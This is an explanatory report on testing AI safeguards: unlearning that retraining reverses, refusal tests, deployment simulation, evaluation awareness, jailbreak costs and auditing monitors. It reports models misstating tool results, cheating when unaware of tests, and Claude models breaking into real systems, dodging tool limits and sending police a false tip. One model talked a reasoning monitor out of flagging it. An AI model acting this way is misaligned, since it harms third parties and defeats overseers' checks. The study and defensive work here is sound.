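Sondej and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the view that unlearning a finished model cannot last. They explain earlier failures by noting that a model's internal activity varies a lot along a few directions, which many topics share, and only slightly along many others, which are more specific. Common unlearning methods made 33 to 41 percent of their measured change along the 50 most prominent directions. Retraining made 34 percent of its change along the same directions, so it easily reversed the unlearning. Editing the shared directions also damages the model, because harmless topics depend on them too.

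Their method, RepSelect, weakens the most prominent directions in each update before applying it, which reduces the share to about 6 percent. They compared it with five common methods on three models and five datasets, allowing every method the same small amount of damage to ordinary text. After retraining, RepSelect still kept the probability of the unwanted answers below the original model's, by a margin 4 to 40 times larger than the best competing method's. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of recalling the hazardous biology facts was 1.7 percent after unlearning and at most 3.3 percent after retraining. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and targeted the same directions did worse than one who used ordinary retraining.

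The multiples are less decisive than they sound because some of the competing methods achieved almost nothing within the permitted damage. On a dataset about abusing animals, RepSelect lowered the probability of each token by only 13 percent. Sondej and colleagues reply that such reductions compound, so the probability of a 50-token answer falls to about 0.001 of its original value (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can give equally harmful advice in other words.

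The retraining budget was also small, at ten passes through 282 texts for biology. Xiao and colleagues, who build on earlier work by Sondej and Yang and also steer unlearning away from the most prominent directions, show why the budget matters. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is how much the model's activity varies along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. They also argue that some of these changes may never be recoverable, because the useful signals average out during retraining. In their best experiment on hacking knowledge, they combined their method with two of Sondej and Yang's earlier techniques. The model's score fell from 57.6 to 25.9 percent after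 unlearning and rose only to 31.6 percent after retraining. With RMU alone it returned to 54.6 percent. Nobody has yet reported either method's results against 305 million tokens of retraining.

### A broken model also resists relearning

A model can fail to relearn a topic because it has lost most of its abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou developed TRIAGE, a set of checks that distinguishes this case from real resistance to relearning. They measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's weights to three kinds of text: the forbidden topic, neighbouring topics that the model should keep, and general text. They applied the checks to 12 unlearning methods and retrained 11 of the resulting versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

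| Effect of unlearning | Examples | Accuracy regained through retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large change on the topic, little on general text | RMU, NPO, SimNPO | 6 to 30 points |
| Large change everywhere | Gradient ascent, gradient difference | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first group had nothing to regain because its methods had not removed anything, and the third was too damaged to regain what it had lost, so the last column alone could make either group look preferable. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set without protecting anything else, made the model about a thousand times worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure. Gradient difference falls in the third group here, but the model that Rosati and colleagues trained with a version of it relearned readily, so the result depends on how aggressively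 the developer applies the method.

Damage can also be limited to particular subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on the forbidden questions by 48 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security by 28 percent. A medical school would notice that loss, but a test of general knowledge might not reveal it. TRIAGE cannot show that a fact is gone, because weights can become more or less sensitive to a text for several reasons, but it does show when a good relearning result needs further checking. RepSelect kept general knowledge within 1 to 2 percent of the original, so general damage does not explain its results.

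### Facts that were too easy to erase

Researchers often test unlearning on facts they planted themselves. They train a finished model on biographies of invented people, then try to make it forget what it learned. This gives the researchers full control, because no other document mentions the facts and nobody could guess them.

Deeb and Roger included a dataset of planted facts, which paired random names with birth years. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35 percent. (It stayed high after RMU.) A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods had apparently erased nearly all of the planted facts. A developer who tested only on planted facts would have concluded that both methods worked, even though the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at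 least 88 percent.

The likely reason is that brief extra training changes a model only superficially, so the change is easy to reverse. Pretraining embeds facts more deeply. The planted facts were convenient for testers but unlike the knowledge that developers want to remove, just as the gravel at Hjerkinn was unlike the ground in a war. Deeb and Roger found the effect in only one dataset, so its usual size is unknown.

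The finding casts doubt on results from two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, which also test the removal of planted facts. It also leaves open whether activation patching, which Lee and colleagues validated on TOFU, works equally well on knowledge from pretraining. Ataee and Triantafillou separate two goals that these benchmarks may not distinguish. *Untraining* removes the influence of particular documents, which may take only a small change to the model. Unlearning a dangerous subject means removing everything the model has absorbed about it, from any source, so a good score on untraining is weak evidence of unlearning.

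### What each kind of removal is worth

Hiding knowledge in a model without removing it can still provide some protection. Most users of a hosted model can only type messages, and many will give up if their first few attempts fail. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach, but warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that the protection needed depends on the attacker. They consider suppressing answers enough against casual users who can only send prompts, but say hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one that never saw the data to be forgotten. None of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

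A user can also give a model back the knowledge that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document needs the model less. That is fair for their test, in which one abstract contained the whole answer, but less reassuring if the user has twenty papers and needs help combining them. A capable model may also infer some missing facts from related knowledge. Removal therefore works best for specific facts that are hard to find and hard to derive.

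### Claims for hosted and open-weight models

The table sets out what each test can support. For a hosted model, it assumes that users cannot see or change the weights.

| Test | What a fail shows | What a pass supports: hosted model | What a pass supports: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | The model gives correct answers when asked directly, though some may be guesses | Direct questions seldom work | Direct questions seldom work on unaltered copies |
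| Rewording | Anyone who finds a suitable wording can get the knowledge | Wordings like those tested seldom work | The same, for unaltered copies |
| Internal probe | The model still holds the knowledge | Somewhat more confidence that untested wordings will fail | This probe found no trace, though another might |
| Reduced precision | Rounding undoes the unlearning | The developer can safely switch to the rounded version tested | This kind of rounding will not restore the knowledge by accident |
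| Relearning | Retraining restores the ability; if held-out facts return, they were hidden | Customers allowed to train their own versions will not restore it within the tested budget | Retraining of the tested kind will not restore it within the tested budget |

The first two tests, backed by monitoring, are often enough for a developer who hosts a model. Relearning matters once customers can train their own versions through the developer's service or someone steals the weights.

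For an open-weight model, the quiz and rewording tests don't measure what altered copies can do, and the developer cannot recall the files if a better attack appears. None of these tests can show that the knowledge has been removed. A judge should ask for the retraining text, the learning rates, the number of steps and the highest score reached, along with the results of the same retraining on an unprotected model and, where one exists, a model that never learned the material. The value of making attackers do this extra work then depends on how many of them it would stop.

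## Testing refusal training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so testers need to measure how often the model reveals it. That depends heavily on who is asking. A casual user might type a harmful request once, in plain words, while a persistent user tries hundreds of wordings and then uses the one that works for every later request. The same model might answer the casual user one time in 1,000 and the persistent user nearly every time.

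A single "refusal rate" does not distinguish ordinary use from a determined attack. Developers often measure it on a fixed list of difficult prompts, many of which got past an earlier model. The list is harder than ordinary use, which is why OpenAI warned that its error rates for GPT-6 Astra do not represent average traffic. But it is easier than a determined attack, because an attacker can write prompts that are not on it. Anyone judging the refusals therefore needs both a failure rate for ordinary use and an estimate of how much effort a determined person needs to get past them.

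### Replaying real conversations

The armies that fired cluster munitions in Kuwait, Iraq and Lebanon did not measure dud rates there by the methods they had used on test ranges. OpenAI has made that kind of comparison for its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the company's method, *deployment simulation*, which has five steps:

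1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading instruction for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
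5. After release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the graders found 24 hateful replies among 200,000 simulated ones, for example, the forecast would be 12 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason at length before answering. More than half came from two weeks in March 2026, soon after GPT-5.4 was released. For that model, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that the model should not produce, such as help with violent crime, and are the most relevant to refusal training. The other nine involve conduct such as inventing facts or misstating what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

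The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Forecasts and field rates

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

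| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
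| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most of the forecasts are close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and field rates from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

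That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for an assumption of no change from the previous model.

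Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with the previous model's rates, scoring each by how probable it made the counts found after release. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, while the previous model's rates were never off by more than a factor of about five.

The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers cannot use this pattern directly because they don't know before release which rates will change. However, it suggests treating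 a large forecast change as a reason to investigate and a small one as noise.

The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. This test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall. In 13 of those cases, the field rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

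Three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in that test, so it could not show whether the rate would rise or fall. In another case, the test got the direction wrong. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1 percent of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, compared with 1.8 percent for GPT-5, but in real use its rate was little more than half of GPT-5's. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine.

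For refusals, the size and direction of the errors matter more than the correlation. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the researchers forecast a total of about 222 cases per 100,000 replies and found about 312, counting a reply twice if it fell under two headings. This test-to-field gap, a factor of about 1.4, is far smaller than the M85 bomblet's gap of roughly 5 to 14 in Lebanon. But the forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories and too high in only two, so a cautious reader would adjust the next forecasts upwards.

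### An unrealistic test environment

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

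An error like this can come from people using the new model differently, or from differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues took conversations from after the release and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again in the simulation. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

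Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfectly realistic environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on. They have since corrected this.

Tools are a harder problem because a web search returns different results from one week to the next, and a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, changing files as it goes. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. To test the imitation, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This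 rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the imitator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI included forecasts for its employees' coding agents in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Changes in what users ask for caused smaller errors, but they complicate any comparison between models. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks, so changes in user requests may not explain all of the variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

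### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can download the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts that Williams and colleagues based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In about 64 percent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

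Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the field rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model works with tools, such as misstating tool results, as for other kinds. People contributed the WildChat conversations in 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample have only one or two user messages, so they are not much like a long coding task.

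Refusals suit this method better, because a harmful request in an ordinary chat looks much as it did in 2024. Auditors can also recognize a harmful answer from the reply alone, without seeing the model's private reasoning. A regulator without access to company data could therefore roughly estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, probably well enough to distinguish 10 failures per 100,000 replies from 1,000.

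Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. Their ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves in dangerous ones. The researchers also consider a less encouraging explanation, that common faults such as invented facts largely determine both rankings.

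### Failures outside the simulation

The same model grades the forecast and the field data, so any failure it misses is left out of both. A grader that overlooked half of all harmful answers would halve both the forecast and the observed failure rates, and the forecasts would look just as accurate. Correcting for this requires people to check a sample of the grader's verdicts.

The study also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes business accounts, software companies that use the programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI learn from their data. Failure rates may be quite different in the excluded traffic. Fable 5.1, for example, failed far more often when Anthropic tested it through the programming interface. Someone planning a crime might also prefer a temporary chat.

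The published rates count failures per 100,000 replies of any kind, not per harmful request. GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies. If one message in 1,000 asked for such help, the model failed on about 11 percent of those requests, but if one in 100 did, it failed on about 1 percent. Evaluators also need the number of harmful requests to calculate the actual failure rate.

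OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside attacks by expert testers. Determined misuse may well be rarer than that. Even if one conversation in 100,000 came from a skilled attacker, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only about two.

Even those two would reveal little, because the simulation reuses the messages an attacker wrote in response to the old model. If the new model refused, the attacker would try something else, but the simulation stops after a single reply.

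### Tests that a model can recognise

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether an exchange came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its *alignment* (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

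| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the exchange a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Real and simulated traffic look much alike on all three measures, whereas ordinary tests are easy to recognise. The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

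A model does not necessarily reason about its graders when a test is obvious. A separate copy of the model correctly labelled 99.9 percent of exchanges from a mathematics competition as tests, but the model showed metagaming in only 1.5 percent of them. The study also did not include OpenAI's difficult refusal prompts, which come from real conversations and may be much harder to recognise as tests, so its near-perfect detection rates don't show that models recognise refusal tests.

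Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the case. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that suppressing this awareness increases covert harmful behaviour, which would make ordinary tests too optimistic. A small experiment points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

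OpenAI found the opposite, with all six models it compared behaving worse in tests than in comparable real work. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), looked at how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect information had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real work also guessed the test's purpose wrong most often.

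The purpose a model infers for a request appears to affect refusals too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, likewise warn that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if the request appears to have no real consequences. A refusal test can therefore overstate or understate the failure rate, and no single correction factor would suit every model.

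Models' awareness of being tested has risen quickly. Hobbhahn gave rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for a later experimental model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. These figures may miss some cases, because a model can act on its awareness without stating it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring only a model's output will systematically miss such cases.

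*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests resemble real use, reducing the information about tests in the training data, and suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested. For refusals, a developer could also send the same harmful requests twice, once in the usual test format and once inside replayed conversations. If the failure rates differed, the rate from the replayed conversations would be the better guide to ordinary use.

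### The effort needed to break a refusal

Developers and governments hire *red teams*, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test how well a safeguard holds up against determined people. Red teams often look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on most harmful requests in a field instead of just one. Finding one may take a long time, but the finder can then reuse it and share it with people who have no skill.

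The British government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and published the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A model could have had a 99 percent refusal rate whether its jailbreak took minutes or hours to find.

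*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It made the estimates after sending several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts to four leading models under the same conditions.

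| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

$14,000 is about 240 times as much as $58. Someone who spends $58 has a technique that works at least three times in four, regardless of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

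These figures are for one set of attacks by someone who makes little effort to learn from failure. Skilled attackers who refined their attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Someone might therefore be able to break those two models for less than the estimated $14,000. The ranking is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since all four models faced the same attacks, but it too will become outdated because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

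A buyer cannot assume that a more capable model resists attack better. Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. How much a developer spends on safeguards appears to matter more. FAR.AI agrees, and points out that every weakness it found was to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

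### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Attackers respond to a better safeguard by looking for another way round it, unlike the soft ground that makes a bomblet's fuze fail, which stays the same when an engineer improves the fuze. Davies describes attackers and defenders adapting to each other, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. A fixed set of test prompts does not adapt, so the test becomes easier to pass as developers train each new model to resist those prompts or similar ones.

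In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 prompts that got past its last model, trains the new model to resist attacks of that kind, and finds that it refuses 995 of them, a failure rate of 0.5 percent. An attacker then tries 300 new approaches. The model resists 299, but the last one works on 80 percent of the attacker's requests. The developer's figure is correct, but it is an average over old attacks. The attacker needs only one new approach that works well, and can keep trying until they find it.

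Testing more prompts of the same kinds would not fix this, because an attacker picks the requests that work rather than drawing them at random.

Fixed tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, let a developer compare two models on identical prompts, and show when an old weakness has returned. A bad result is also informative, since a model that fails against old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports fixed jailbreak tests separately from those that run over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

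If a developer claims that a safeguard resists determined users, the testers should have been free to study it and change their approach after each failure. Their report should state how much time and money they spent, how skilled they were, what access they had and what success rate counted as a break. A judge can weigh a claim like "No universal jailbreak in 200 hours by experts who could see which filter had stopped them", but can weigh "Resists 99.5 percent of jailbreaks" only if the developer explains which jailbreaks these were and who chose them.

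The date of the test also matters because a jailbreak found a month later would make a clean result obsolete. The developer of a hosted model could at least add a defence against it.

### Refusals in open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot add that defence to copies people have already downloaded. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing. This is generally easier than reversing unlearning, because refusal training leaves the knowledge intact and the extra training only has to change whether the model answers. Evaluators cannot judge such a copy by the original model's failure rate in ordinary use or by how hard the original is to jailbreak, because the copy no longer refuses.

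Removing the refusals from an open-weight model may give users access to considerable skills. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer presents refusal training as a safeguard for an open-weight release, a judge should ask how much further training it takes to remove the refusals and how well the model performs afterwards. If a short, cheap training run removes them and the model loses none of its ability, the refusals protect only against people who use the model without modifying it.

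## Measuring failures after release

A developer can estimate how often a released safeguard fails without seeing every failure, but only by finding out how many failures its detectors miss. Most of the work therefore goes into testing the detectors.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, the developer draws conversations at random from real traffic and has a grader, usually another model, flag the failures. The grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it also flags. If p is the true failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations flagged is

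q = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 30 of every 100,000 conversations, and 10 of those flags are false alarms. The developer would see the same 30 flags whether the grader catches 60 percent of real failures, which would mean about 33 failures per 100,000 conversations, or only 10 percent, which would mean about 200.

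Sampling error matters less than this. With 30 flags in a sample of 100,000, the long-run flag rate could plausibly be from 20 to 43 per 100,000. After correcting for false flags and a 60 percent detection rate, that means 17 to 55 true failures per 100,000.

The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because people can read the 30 flagged conversations and discard the mistakes. Measuring the detection rate also requires finding the failures among the 99,970 conversations that the grader passed. If the grader catches 60 percent of failures, about one in 7,500 of those conversations is a failure, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would find none 88 percent of the time. If it catches 10 percent, about one in 560 is a failure, and the reviewer would find none 17 percent of the time. Finding none would therefore favour the better grader by only about five to one.

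Reviewers can find more failures by reading mainly the conversations that the grader almost flagged. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would still miss failures that the grader rated as clearly harmless, such as a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. Developers also tend to measure the detection rate on known failures. This overstates the rate, so the failure rate corrected for missed cases comes out too low.

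### Planted cases

A more direct way to measure detection is to write some failures, hide them among real conversations and count how many the grader flags:

detection rate = planted cases flagged ÷ planted cases

If the detector flags 30 of 50 planted cases, its estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 45 to 74 percent. In the example above, this uncertainty alone would mean a true rate of between 27 and 44 failures per 100,000 conversations. If the planted cases follow the same route as real traffic, they also show whether the detector is switched on.

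Governments have tested airport screeners like this for decades by sending undercover agents through checkpoints with imitation weapons. The US General Accounting Office told Congress in 2000 that American screeners had missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in tests in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. It also reported that screeners did much worse when the tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might try. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from the Department of Homeland Security in which screeners had missed 67 of 70 planted items.

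The methods differed too much for these figures to measure a decline, but they show how far an estimate of attempts can fall short when the planted cases are too easy. If screeners catch 80 percent of weapons, 100 seizures imply 125 attempts, but if they catch 3 in 70, 100 seizures imply about 2,300.

Past failures can also serve as planted cases. Anthropic took three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and checked whether its monitors would have caught them. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event,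 missed the incident that worried Anthropic most because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

Catching two out of three known incidents is compatible with any detection rate from about 9 to 99 percent. Known incidents are also a biased sample, since they include only the ones somebody found. A developer would learn more by asking people who don't know how the monitor works to write new cases of varying difficulty, and reporting a detection rate for each level.

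Planting cases requires traffic that somebody monitors. The developer of an open-weight model has none, but a company that runs the model for its own customers could plant cases in their traffic.

### Testing again on a schedule

A safeguard that passed its tests in January may fail in March because somebody has found a new jailbreak and shared it. Developers can limit how long such a weakness lasts by repeating their tests, as maintenance engineers do with alarms. If new weaknesses appear at random, every M days on average, and a perfect test every T days leads to an immediate repair, then

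share of time compromised = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/M)) ÷ (T/M)

When T is much shorter than M, this is roughly T ÷ 2M, because the average weakness appears halfway between two tests. With a new weakness every 90 days on average, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of time compromised |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 15% |
| 90 days | 37% |

Real tests and repairs are slower and less reliable. If each repair took ten days, monthly testing would leave the safeguard compromised about 24 percent of the time. If each test had a 50 percent chance of finding a given weakness, the safeguard would be compromised more than a third of the time, even with immediate repairs. A tester who sends the same prompts every month may do worse, because those prompts will probably keep missing any weakness they miss once.

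The main bias comes from M, which developers can estimate only from the weaknesses they find. If they miss half of them, new weaknesses will seem to appear half as often as they do. The formula also measures time rather than failures, so a jailbreak that spreads quickly may let through far more than 15 percent of a month's harmful requests.

Anyone can re-test an open-weight model, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. If a new weakness appears every 90 days on average, the chance that at least one exists is 63 percent after 90 days and 98 percent after a year, no matter how often the model is tested.

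### Two ways of finding the same failures

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Developers can do the same with two independent detection channels, such as an automated audit and reports from outside researchers:

total failures ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ overlap

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures each channel finds, and the overlap is the number found by both. Suppose the audit finds 60 failures, researchers report 40, and 12 appear in both. The audit caught 12 of the researchers' 40, or 30 percent. If it also caught 30 percent of all failures, there were 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 in total. The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 of them, so they missed 112.

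This estimate is too low when both channels catch the same easy cases. For example, 1,000 failures might include 100 obvious ones and 900 subtle ones, with each channel catching 60 percent of the obvious ones and 2 percent of the subtle ones. Each channel then finds 78 failures on average, with an overlap of about 36, so the formula gives a total of about 170 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately would solve the problem in principle, but the expected overlap among the subtle failures is less than one. The actual overlap would usually be zero, and the formula can't divide by zero.

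The estimated total will instead be too high when the channels search different places. If one covers chats and the other covers coding agents, they will hardly ever find the same failure, and the estimate will be far too high.

It helps to choose channels that are unlikely to be fooled by the same thing. The model's argument that its surroundings were simulated might have misled two monitors that both read its written reasoning, but a monitor that checked only its actions would not have been exposed to that argument.

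Two-channel estimates can also work for open-weight models if both channels are outside the developer's control. For example, a hotline and a police unit might each collect images made with altered copies of one image generator. They would need to be able to tell which images came from that generator and which of those both had found.

### Failures found by looking back

A developer that keeps its records can search them again once it knows what to look for. Anthropic found the three break-ins described above by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. That search overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had also been online. Anthropic came across them in August 2026, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in from January.

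Correcting for the grader's mistakes would not have revealed the fourth case, because the formula applies only to the records searched. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four break-ins again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring, but four cases are very few, and they were not a random sample of all the break-ins, since all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Even with a random sample, finding four out of four would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the detection rate is above 47 percent.

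A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

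On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. An automated process was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police page about the killing, it submitted a form suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, then shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

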